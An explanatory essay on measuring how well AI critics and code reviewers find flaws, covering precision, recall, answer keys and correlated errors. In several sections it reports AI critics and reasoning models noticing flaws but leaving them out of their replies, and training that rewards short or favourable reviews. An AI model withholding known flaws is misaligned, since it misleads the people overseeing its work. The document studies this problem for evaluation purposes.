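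*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. It reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) within OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, which judged short, isolated pieces of code, this reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs.

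The evidence of the AI reviewer's accuracy comes mostly from how programmers respond to its comments. They change their code after 52.7% of the comments, and over 80% of the reactions to the comments are positive.

A code change doesn't prove that there was a flaw. If a comment warns that a function fails on an empty list, the author may add a one-line check without finding out whether the program ever passes it an empty list. The author may also be accepting a suggestion that is a matter of taste, or just want the comment to go away. Conversely, an author may leave a real bug in a script that nobody will run again. Trębacz and colleagues point out that even a correct comment can be a nuisance, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook. The reviewer's precision could therefore be higher or lower than 52.7%.

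Codex often helps authors make these changes, and the same underlying model reviews the code. That model may therefore report a flaw and write the fix, while the author only approves it. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code would be much better evidence that the flaw was real.

The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of pull request differ. The lower figure might mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or that people take less care over code they didn't write.

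OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct then saves 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes on average. One with a 30% chance loses 6 minutes on average, and the break-even point is 37.5%. If checking takes 40 minutes, the break-even point rises to 75%. A reviewer that posts only the comments it expects to save time will therefore hold back many flaws that are hard to check, so its accepted comments will mainly be about flaws that are easier to check.

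Trębacz and colleagues also tested how well the reviewer works with less computation, using serious issues that an earlier review model had reported and the developers who wrote the code had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of these issues even with a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code. But if it reported a new issue when given more computation, the test could not show whether that report was correct.

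They say that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, which is a sign of success that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a comment. They give no figures, and other changes in how OpenAI's engineers work could have contributed.

### Errors in published papers

Papers that have passed peer review are a harder test, since several specialists have already read them. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 that looks only for objective errors, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. One model reports errors and a second tries to remove false reports. The checker reported an average of 4.7 errors per paper across 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues.

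The researchers randomly selected 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious error. They checked all 316 reported errors in these papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. This rate may not hold for papers with only minor reported errors, so it can't simply be applied to the average of 4.7.

The raters had written the study themselves, and they read the checker's reports before giving their verdicts. They had the expertise to judge the claims, but they had also built the checker. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists accepted a similar share of criticisms and often disagreed about which ones were wrong. Bianchi and colleagues reduced the room for disagreement by excluding matters such as novelty and writing quality.

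For some errors, readers don't have to trust the raters. One paper claimed to prove that its method for summarizing graphs (sets of nodes joined by links) always gives different graphs different summaries. The checker flagged a step in the proof, and the human reviewer then showed that the theorem itself was false.

The reviewer's counterexample uses two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. The nodes have the values 0 and 2 in the first graph, and 1 and 3 in the second. The method applies a function to each value, then pools the old and new values. The reviewer chose a function that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, which the theorem allows. The first graph's values become 1 and 3 and the second's become 0 and 2, so both graphs have the same pool, {0, 1, 2, 3}. Anyone can check the counterexample in a minute, and it shows more than the checker had claimed.

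Other confirmations establish less. In a robotics paper, the text gave 500 optimization steps and a table gave 1,000. A reader can confirm the contradiction by looking at both pages, but can't tell which number is right.

Many of the false reports came from mistakes made by the software that converted the papers to text. In one case it dropped a square root, so the checker's copy gave an error rate of 1/*n* where the paper correctly had 1/√*n*. A rater could reject this "error" at once by opening the original, but might have confirmed it after reading only the converted text. The checker also misread unusual notation, even when the paper had defined it.

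Severity was harder to settle than correctness. Among the 263 confirmed errors, the checker marked 76 as potentially serious and the human reviewers marked 86. Of the 100 errors that at least one side marked, both marked 62. The human reviewers also disagreed with each other about severity.

The checker sometimes proposed a wrong fix for a confirmed error. It proposed 207 fixes for 240 confirmed errors, and the researchers judged 157 of the fixes correct, so about a quarter were inadequate. This is another reason not to treat a change as proof that the critic was entirely right.

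Researchers can check the AI's claims without asking anyone about them, by comparing them with reviews that people have already written. Parsa and Rezaei (2026) did this in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, using submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In a test on ten papers, their best method of generating concerns covered 78.7% of the issues in the human reviews. A match is useful evidence because the human reviewer raised the issue without being prompted by the AI's critique, though both could still be mistaken. Human reviews are incomplete, so Parsa and Rezaei separately assessed whether the AI's other concerns might be valid.

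### When the author admits the flaw

Authors know what they meant and usually have little to gain by conceding an error that isn't there. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) quotes researchers who used an AI reviewer in trial programs for two conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning. One reported "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". Correcting it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages of technical material. Another wrote that the AI had found a problem that made a proof invalid, which they then fixed.

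In the first case, people recognized a flaw that they had failed to find. They knew the work better than any outside rater and had been looking at it for months, yet they called the bug simple once they saw it. But the quotations cover only selected successes, so they don't show how many reports were wrong.

An admission of error is stronger evidence when it is public and hurts whoever makes it. In October 2026, a day after releasing its 722 mathematics manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of news summaries, reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements.

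Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits experts. Both could be true if the experts worked for OpenAI or took part in its audit. Neither account credits an AI critic, so the withdrawal is evidence about how people confirm flaws in AI-written work, not about how well AI finds them.

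Dan Roberts, a research leader at OpenAI, publicly confirmed the withdrawal, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Each withdrawn manuscript also carries a note explaining the gap, which other mathematicians can check. The withdrawal establishes that the arguments failed as written, but unlike the counterexample about graphs, it doesn't establish that the theorems are false.

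The small number of withdrawals also does not show that the other manuscripts are sound. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that Lean has not checked.

### Security reports with and without a crash

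A reproducible failure can save much of the work of checking a reported security flaw. Suppose the maintainers of an image library receive two reports. The first includes a small file that crashes the library. The second contains a confident, detailed claim that a certain function writes past the end of its memory, but no file that triggers the problem. The maintainers can test the first report by opening the file. To test the second, they have to trace every route to the function and see whether the program has already checked the size of the data.

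If one in 20 reports of the second kind is real and each takes three hours to check, the maintainers spend 60 hours for every real flaw. If every report came with a file that took five minutes to test, they could test all 20 in under two hours.

The maintainers have to run the file themselves, because a language model can produce a fake crash log. They also need to work out what the crash shows. If it happens only in a test program that uses the library in a way its documentation forbids, the library may have no flaw. If it happens in normal use, they have confirmed a bug, but not that an attacker could use it to take control of a computer.

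A failed reproduction is weaker evidence than a successful one. Some crashes depend on timing or on a particular version of the software, so a report can be true even if the maintainers see nothing go wrong. They can reject the claim that a given file crashes a given version every time, but they may have to leave open whether the flaw exists.

### Which confirmations depend least on opinion?

Reproducing a flaw is the form of confirmation that depends least on the rater's opinion. Raters can run the program to see whether it crashes, or do the arithmetic to check that the two graphs have the same summary. They don't have to find the critic convincing, though they still have to agree on what the program or theorem was supposed to do.

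An author's admission comes next, but it is still a judgement. A busy author may concede a point to a fluent critic without checking it, especially if the correction is easy. An admission is less likely to be made out of politeness if the author then has to write several new pages or publicly withdraw the work.

An outside expert's verdict ranks lower, because the expert may misunderstand what the author intended and loses little by accepting a false claim. The verdicts of the contractors who re-rated the "flawless" answers are among the weakest of this kind, since the contractors worked from the critique and did not necessarily know the subject. User reactions rank last, because a positive reaction can mean that a comment was correct, useful, polite or just harmless, and a code change is often little better as evidence.

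This order applies to the evidence for each claim, not to whole studies. Most of the 263 confirmed errors in the study by Bianchi and colleagues rest on expert verdicts, but the counterexample about graphs ranks with a reproduced crash. If an expert writes down the reason for a verdict so that others can check it, the verdict no longer depends on the expert's authority.

The order also doesn't indicate how important a flaw is. In a paper on optimal control, the checker flagged a calculation that divided one probability distribution by another to compare them. One was spread continuously over a region, while the other put all its probability on a single point, so the ratio the proof needed did not exist. The human reviewer agreed and found that the mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. The mistake could not have shown up as a crash, and a reader needs some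 measure theory to see that the reviewer is right.

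## What does a confirmed flaw say about the flaws a critic left out?

Suppose a critic reports five flaws in a program, and a rater tests them and confirms that all five are real. The critic's precision is 100%. Its recall is also 100% if the program has only those five flaws, but 10% if the program has fifty. The rater would give the same five verdicts in both cases.

A witness lets a rater check a claim, so it doesn't help with a flaw the critic never mentioned. To notice the omission, the rater has to find the flaw without help, which the critic was supposed to make unnecessary. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors whether each critique had missed any clear and severe problem, but warned that contractors may struggle to spot important issues that critiques miss. A contractor who reports no omission may have read a complete critique, or may have overlooked the same bug as the critic.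 In the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, unassisted raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time. If raters were equally likely to notice a flaw that a critique had omitted, they would call that critique complete 73% of the time.

A long list of flaws is not good evidence of completeness either. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested models with and without telling them how many errors to expect in a text. When GPT-5.4 was given the number, its score for reporting the right *number* of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but its score for reporting the right errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found more of the right errors when given the number, but the length of the two models' lists would not have shown this difference.

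### How much critics miss when somebody can count

Measuring recall requires a way to identify flaws that doesn't depend on what critics report, such as planting flaws or running hidden tests. Dong (2026) used hidden tests in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. A small Claude model wrote short Python functions, and Dong selected 110 that passed the tests supplied with the task but failed a larger set that neither the author model nor the critic could see. A critic from a different company read each program eight times.

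On average, a single reading raised a serious objection to 10.7% of the defective programs. At least one of the eight readings did so for 30.0% of them, and for 16.0% of the correct programs used for comparison. The eighth reading still added about two percentage points, so more readings would probably have flagged more defective programs. The 30.0% may overstate how many defects were found, because Dong counted any serious objection, whether or not it described the actual defect. But these were hard cases, since every program had already passed one set of tests.

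Critics do much better on some other tasks. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, the system best at finding flaws reported 64% of the critical ones and 47% of the minor ones, while human reviewers reported 31% and 25%. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers of code that describes computer hardware. It found that they rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs, and that tests with artificial bugs had failed to reveal some of the reviewers' misses. A rater therefore can't assume that a critic's recall on one kind of work will be similar on another.

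### Three reasons for the same silence

A critic may leave out a flaw because it doesn't detect it, can't explain it, or withholds it. Suppose a critic reviews the function that should open only files in "/safedir" but also accepts "/safedir_private/keys". It might have nothing in its processing that distinguishes the function from a secure one. It might give the function a high probability of being insecure, because the code resembles insecure code in its training data, but be unable to name a path that gets through. Or it might work out such a path and still leave it out of the critique, for example because its training rewarded short or favorable reviews. This counts as withholding even if the critic has no intention to deceive.

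The rater sees the same critique in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A critic that doesn't know about a flaw needs more ability or more information. One that can't explain the flaw may benefit from several attempts, or from a tool that searches for a failing input. If a critic withholds flaws, its developer has to change what the training rewards.

A single comment can also correctly describe what goes wrong without explaining why. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined the reasons models gave when they correctly rejected buggy programs. On one set of programs, GPT-4o described the symptom correctly 98% of the time but identified the type of bug only 59% of the time. A rater who runs such a program can confirm that its output is wrong even when the comment doesn't identify the cause.

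### Measuring what a model knows but does not say

Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much a model's critiques leave out of what it knows. They compared its ability to tell whether an answer is flawed, which they call discrimination, with its ability to point out the flaw. The test works as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. Acting as a discriminator, it gives each answer a probability of being flawed. The researchers pick the answer with the lower probability.
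3. Acting as a critic, it writes a critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the problem is, and the researchers pick the answer with the less severe problem.
4. The researchers measure how much better each pick is than an answer chosen at random.

A method that always picks the better of two answers wins 75% of the time against a random choice from the same pair, because half the time the random choice is the same answer, which counts as half a win. A coin toss wins 50%. If the discriminator picks the better answer 80% of the time and choosing by critiques picks it 70% of the time, their win rates are 65% and 60%, and the critique-discrimination gap is 5 points. A positive gap suggests the model can detect some bad answers without being able to show a person what is wrong with them.

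The gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, the logic task in which a critique identifies an unsatisfied clause. As models got larger, the gap for summaries stayed about the same. But the gap was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions, meaning that answers chosen using the critiques were better than those chosen using the discriminator.

Saunders and colleagues attribute the negative gap, where a model seems to explain more than it knows, to the checking of the critiques. In the addition task, a critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one, and a program checks the claim. If the model only weakly suspects the fourth digit, the discriminator has to judge the answer from that suspicion, whereas the critic can name the digit and have the program check it. Writing out the critique may also help the model work out whether the answer is wrong.

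A positive gap can also appear when the critic has left nothing out. The discriminator may mark a summary down because it matches the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor, without detecting any particular flaw in it. For summaries, the researchers also relied on people to decide which answer was better, and people miss flaws.

They avoided this second problem by using pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The discriminator told them apart better than the model's own scores for its critiques did, even when the model wrote many critiques and used the best-scoring one. This supports the idea that the critiques left something out, though the discriminator might still have been responding to style.

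CriticGPT provides evidence in the other direction. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell whether a program contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract a model's knowledge. A discriminator's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a critic could report, and a gap of zero between the two would not prove that a critic reports every flaw it can detect. The 54% figure is also not evidence that critics detect more bugs overall, because the researchers chose cases where the discriminator had failed.

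Training may also cause a critic to omit flaws. McAleese and colleagues found that one version of CriticGPT stopped reporting types of error that were rare among the planted bugs it was trained on, and that it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. Both started from the same pretrained model, so CriticGPT may have learned not to report some errors. But ChatGPT had also received more training, so some of the difference may be in ability. A rater who confirmed this critic's reports would have had no sign that it had stopped reporting whole types of error.

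### Flaws that appear in the reasoning but not in the reply

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply, so researchers can also check that reasoning for flaws the reply leaves out. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a word problem that contradicts itself about how much yarn someone used, giving "1/4 of a skein" in one place and "182 yards" in another. In its reasoning, the model DeepSeek-R1 noticed the contradiction and chose an interpretation, but its answer did not mention the contradiction.

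*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models notice a flaw but leave it out of their reply, using questions with images that contain an error or lack essential information. On average, five reasoning models noticed the flaw while reasoning in 47% of cases but mentioned it in their replies in only 28%. The models left out an average of 46% of the flaws they had noticed, ranging from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for a ByteDance model. All five noticed flaws at about the same rate, so most of the difference between their replies came from how many of those flaws they mentioned.

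However, the models were answering questions and had not been asked to look for flaws. When a model is asked for a critique, reporting flaws is the task, so it may omit a much smaller share of them. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what a model has detected, so a flaw absent from the reasoning may still have influenced the reply.

Dong's results suggest that models leave out some flaws even when asked for criticism. One critic came from the company whose model had written the programs. In eight readings, it raised serious objections to only about 4% of the defective programs, but it made some comment, serious or minor, on 59% of them. It also commented on 34% of the correct programs, so many of its comments were probably unrelated to the hidden defects. But the higher rate on defective programs suggests that the critic noticed some real problems and graded them as minor,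 so a rater who saw only its serious objections would not have learned of them.

Whether a critic stays silent about a defective program also depends partly on its instructions. When Dong added a sentence telling the main critic to look for what the visible tests did not cover, the critic raised serious objections to 25 of 56 defective programs in a single reading, up from 10. Objections to correct programs also rose, by 12.5 percentage points, although chance could explain that increase.

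### When silence is bad news

Economists study a similar problem, in which someone can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a skeptical audience can force people to reveal such evidence. Suppose every used car has an inspection score from 1 to 10, with each score equally common, and sellers can show the certificate for free. If buyers assume that a car without a certificate is average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or more will show the certificate. The remaining cars then average 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 show theirs too. This process, called unraveling, continues until every seller with a score above 1 has shown the certificate. A buyer should therefore treat a missing certificate as a score of 1.

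A rater can use the same rule where a critic can prove that part of an answer is sound. If the instructions require the critic to run a program on an empty list and attach the result, the rater can treat a missing result as a failed test. For a 3-SAT answer, the critic can show which variable satisfies each clause, and the rater should suspect any clause the critic skips.

For most flaws, no such certificate exists. A critic can prove a bug exists by giving a failing input, but it usually can't prove that there are no others, and it can't prove that it looked hard and found nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined a similar obstacle in business, asking why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it would not reduce the company's future earnings. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, explain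 that unraveling stops when the sender may have no information and can't prove it. A manager with bad news can then pass for one with no news, just as a critic that withholds a flaw can pass for one that never found it.

Suppose 40% of answers contain a serious flaw, and a critic finds it half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the critic reports everything it finds, an answer it reports no flaw in has a 25% chance of being flawed. If it found 95% of the flaws and reported them all, that chance would be about 3%. But if it withholds everything it finds, the chance stays at 40%, however good the critic is. The rater can't interpret the critic's silence without knowing what share of flaws it finds and what share of those it reports, and a record of confirmed flaws doesn't provide either number.

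### Does a rival critic help?

A second informant might reveal what the first leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied when competition between informants brings out all the relevant facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what each informant wants. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, but it can help when the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed.

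A rater who couldn't have found the flaws is poorly informed about them. Two critics that gain when an answer is approved may both withhold the same bug. A critic rewarded for getting the answer rejected has an incentive to report the bug, and a model defending the answer has an incentive to expose false reports.

But a rival can report only what it knows. Kartik and colleagues point out that most earlier work assumed all informed parties have the same information. In their model, each party has its own evidence, and if disclosure is free, adding a rival doesn't change what the others disclose, so the decision-maker gains only what the rival itself reports.

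Costs change this result. If disclosing evidence is costly, adding a rival informant can make the others disclose less, and the person deciding can end up worse off with two informants than with one, even if the two have opposite interests. If *concealing* evidence is costly, a rival makes the others disclose more. One concealment cost that Kartik and colleagues mention is the $70 million that US regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

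Penalties for long critiques or rejected claims act as disclosure costs for a critic, as does the effort of constructing a witness. A developer could create a concealment cost by penalizing a critic whenever someone later confirms a serious flaw that it left out. But the developer usually can't tell whether the critic withheld the flaw or never found it, so the penalty would apply in both cases. It would also encourage the critic to report every faint suspicion, which would reduce its precision. These economic models describe people who choose what to reveal, so researchers would have to test whether training pushes critics in the same directions.

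### Estimating the flaws that nobody reported

Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, describes a version that the mathematician George Pólya proposed in 1975 for proofreaders. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, then:

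total number of errors ≈ *a* · *b* / *c*

Suppose two critics review a program. One finds 20 real flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second critic found 10 of the first one's 20 flaws, which suggests it finds about half of all flaws. If its 15 flaws are about half, the program would have about 30 in total. Together the critics have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about 5 would remain unfound.

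The estimate assumes that the critics are independent, meaning that a flaw found by one critic is no more likely than other flaws to be found by the second. If the critics have the same blind spots, their lists overlap more. With an overlap of 14, the formula gives 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21 flaws. The critics have found 21 different flaws between them, so their combined list looks complete. But the formula estimates only the number of flaws that critics like these can find, and the program may still contain 30 flaws, 9 of which neither critic can see.

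Critics with different specialties cause the opposite error. If one is good at security and the other at arithmetic, they might share only 5 flaws, and the estimate would rise to 60. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small, since an overlap of 8 gives an estimate of about 38 flaws and an overlap of 12 gives 25.

False acceptances also distort the estimate. If raters wrongly accept five extra claims from each critic, and the false claims don't overlap, the estimate becomes 25 × 20 / 10 = 50. To estimate omissions, the method therefore needs reliable verdicts on each claim, and someone has to recognize when two differently worded comments describe the same flaw.

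### Different models often make the same mistakes

Using critics from different companies doesn't make them independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Better critics may therefore each miss fewer flaws but share a larger proportion of their misses.

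Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human raters on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli used a standard formula to convert the average correlation between the models' errors, *r*, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

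*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that errors correlated less across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), but its 21 judges still amounted to about 2.6 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges amounted to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

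These studies asked models to choose between answers, not to find flaws. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. On 98% of questions, at least one model was right. A vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but a rater who can check a witness needs only one critic to report the flaw. Shared errors therefore harm estimates of how many flaws remain more than they harm the search for flaws.

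In Dong's study, twenty readings by critics from three model families caught 48% of the defective programs, compared with 30% for eight readings by one critic, but false alarms on correct programs rose from 16% to 36%. All three families missed the same 57 of the 110 defective programs. After forty readings by critics from six families, 32 defective programs still had no serious objection.

Many of these shared misses may come from gaps in the task descriptions rather than from the critics. Two AI raters judged that in 25 of the 32 cases, the description did not settle what the hidden tests required. In such cases, a critic that saw only the description and the program could not have known which behavior would count as wrong, and adding more critics would not have supplied that information.

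A human reviewer may miss different flaws than the critic does, but only if the two work separately. Tufano and colleagues studied developers who started from ChatGPT's review and added hardly anything to it. If one of them were the second reviewer in the capture–recapture calculation, the two lists would be almost the same, and the estimated number of missed issues would be close to zero, even though ChatGPT had named fewer than half of them.

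## Is it circular to grade critics by flaws that critics revealed?

A critic reports a flaw, a rater reads the report and believes it, and the rater's verdict goes into an answer key. A developer then uses the key to score critics, including the one that reported the flaw. If the key contains only flaws that this critic revealed, its recall is 100% no matter how many others it missed.

A rater may accept a false claim because the critic argued it well, which puts an error into the answer key. Even if every claim in the key is true, the key may cover only the kinds of flaw that the critic can find.

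### Depending on a critic without trusting it

A rater might never have tried the path "/safedir_private/keys" without the critic's hint, but running the program on it confirms the flaw. The hint led to the verdict, but the evidence for the verdict is the program's behavior, so using the verdict to grade the critic is not circular.

The dependence was harmful in the *STORYSUMM* case of the curse, where raters accepted GPT-4's mistaken objection. If a developer graded GPT-4 by their verdict, it would get a point for misleading them.

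A developer can make the two cases easier to tell apart by storing the witness in the key beside the verdict. Someone who has never read the critique can then run the test or look up the passage. If the key contains only "confirmed", a later checker must rely on the first rater's opinion.

### A key built from one critic

Suppose critic A reviews a program and reports eight real flaws, all confirmed by raters. These eight become the answer key. Critic B then reports six real flaws, but only two of them are in the key. Graded against the key, B has a precision of 2/6, or 33%, and a recall of 2/8, or 25%. A scores 100% on both, although neither critic has made a false claim.

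If raters check B's other four reports and add them to the key, it grows to 12 flaws. Both critics then have a precision of 100%, and recall is 67% for A and 50% for B. If the program really has 24 flaws, their true recall is 33% and 25%, so the larger key still overstates recall for both critics but gets the ratio between them right. A third critic that later reported five of the other 12 flaws would unfairly score zero until raters checked its reports too.

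False acceptances distort the scores further. If two of A's eight confirmed flaws are not real, a critic that makes the same two mistakes gets credit for them, and a critic that avoids them seems to have missed two flaws.

Figures in *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) show how much a key like this could inflate a similar critic's score. The researchers took January 2025 snapshots of 20 software projects and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. AI agents then searched the snapshots without access to the later history. GPT-5.6 Luna found 7.6% of the maintainers' bugs in an average run, but on average 57% of the findings from one Luna run also turned up in another. A key built from one run would therefore have given the next a recall of about 57%.

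Luna's tendency to find certain types of bug does not explain the whole gap, because even within a single type, its runs typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' list. Other models tended to find and miss the same bugs as Luna. They found 87% of the maintainers' bugs that all nine Luna runs had found, but only 5% of those that no Luna run had found.

### What benchmarks do with real flaws outside the key

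Some benchmarks count real flaws outside their answer key as the critic's mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) grades reviewers against 150 planted errors and counts a correct report of any other defect as a false positive. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) leaves out precision and reports only how many known flaws each reviewer found, because an unmatched comment may be valid. This scoring doesn't penalize discoveries, but a critic could raise its score by reporting as many possible flaws as it can.

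Paina and colleagues instead checked a sample of the unmatched findings. With their standard method, no agent had a precision above 8.1% against the maintainers' list. Yet a panel of AI judges, told to demonstrate each bug with a working example, confirmed 84% of the sampled findings that were not on the list. Luna was on this panel and was also one of the agents being tested, so the grading could again have been circular. To check the panel, the researchers graded 180 findings by hand without knowing which model had reported them or what the panel had decided. They agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 findings where both reached a conclusion.

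Expert-made keys have gaps as well. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) examined a list of 136 issues in 50 pull requests. Each time people reviewed the pull requests again, they found real issues that the previous round had missed, with no sign that the list was nearing completion. In 41 cases, at least three unrelated families of review tools raised a concern missing from the list. Many of the concerns that the researchers inspected were real bugs, though tools may also agree because they share biases from training. At least three issues on the list were wrong or debatable, including an objection to a Python 3.13 feature in a project written for that version.

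Zhang and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark from what developers do after a tool comments on their code. A suggestion counts as useful if the developer acts on it. To measure a tool's recall, the benchmark takes the issues fixed after the review and calculates what share of them the tool had raised. The benchmark covers more than 500,000 pull requests, but developers have usually had the chance to read the tool's comments before they act. If a pull request has ten flaws, the tool reports two, and the developer fixes only those two, the tool's recall is 100% by this measure.

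The two benchmarks ranked 11 tools similarly on precision, with a correlation of 0.69, but the correlation was −0.05 on a score that combines precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues expected recall to differ, because developers postpone some valid issues and experts don't know every project's priorities. Recall may also differ because the tools influence what developers fix.

### Choosing before seeing the flaw

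*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a complete answer key by asking a judge only which of two experiment designs is sounder. One design comes from a published machine-learning paper. The other is a copy in which a model changed one detail so that the experiment would no longer properly support its claim. For example, the changed design might choose its settings using the data it is later tested on. The original may have other flaws, but the changed design shares them, so they don't affect the comparison. The strongest models chose the original in both presentation orders for just under 80% of the 1,858 pairs.

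Claude Opus 4.6 planned and wrote the changes, and it also ran most of the automatic checks on whether they were real flaws. The researchers therefore asked people with graduate-level training to review 210 pairs, with one reviewer per pair. The reviewers first chose a design without knowing which one the model had changed. They then saw the change and an explanation of why it was a flaw, and judged whether the flaw was real and serious enough to matter.

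| Choice before the explanation | Pairs | Judged valid afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 123 | 93% |
| Changed design | 73 | 63% |
| Unclear | 14 | 43% |

The people in the second row had preferred the flawed design, but most later accepted that it was flawed. Some probably recognized a problem they had overlooked, while others may have deferred to the explanation. Without false explanations mixed in as controls, we can't tell how many did each. Still, 27 of the 73 reviewers declined to call the flaw valid.

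Of the 166 pairs that reviewers judged valid, 52 came from people who had not chosen the original beforehand. A cautious developer could drop those 52 to get a more trustworthy answer key, but that would remove many of the flaws that people recognize only with help, which are the ones a critic is most useful for.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Medical researchers faced a similar problem when they compared new tests, such as DNA-based tests for chlamydia, with an imperfect standard. In a method called discrepant analysis, they ran both tests on every specimen, then used a third test only where the first two disagreed. Hadgu (1996) pointed out in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that this method makes the new test look better than it is, even if the third test is perfect.

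The problem is that the first two tests can agree on a specimen and both be wrong. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) illustrates this with 3,000 hypothetical specimens. A perfect third test checks 200 random specimens from each of four groups, and each sample gives an estimate for its whole group.

| Result of the first two tests | Specimens | Share infected | Estimated infections |
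|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Only the new test positive | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Only the old test positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Both negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The new test detects 1,950 of the 2,040 infections, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 95.6%. It would seem to detect 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%, if judged against the old test alone. If researchers rechecked every disagreement and assumed that the tests were right whenever they agreed, it would seem to detect 2,040 of 2,070, or 98.6%. They would count 90 shared false alarms as infections and miss the 60 infections that neither test detected. The rechecked figure is closer to the truth than 90% in this example, but Hawkins and colleagues note that neither figure is always closer.

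A developer does something similar by checking a critic's unmatched claims and nothing else. Suppose the critic found *k* of the *n* flaws in the key, and raters then accept *m* of its other claims. Its recall changes as follows:

*k* / *n* → (*k* + *m*) / (*n* + *m*)

Each accepted claim raises the critic's recall, unless the critic had already found everything in the key. In the earlier example, B's recall rose from 2/8 to 6/12. Nobody rechecks the claims that matched the key or looks for flaws that the critic missed and the key doesn't include. If the developer adds accepted claims only from its own critic, the longer key also lowers competitors' recall.

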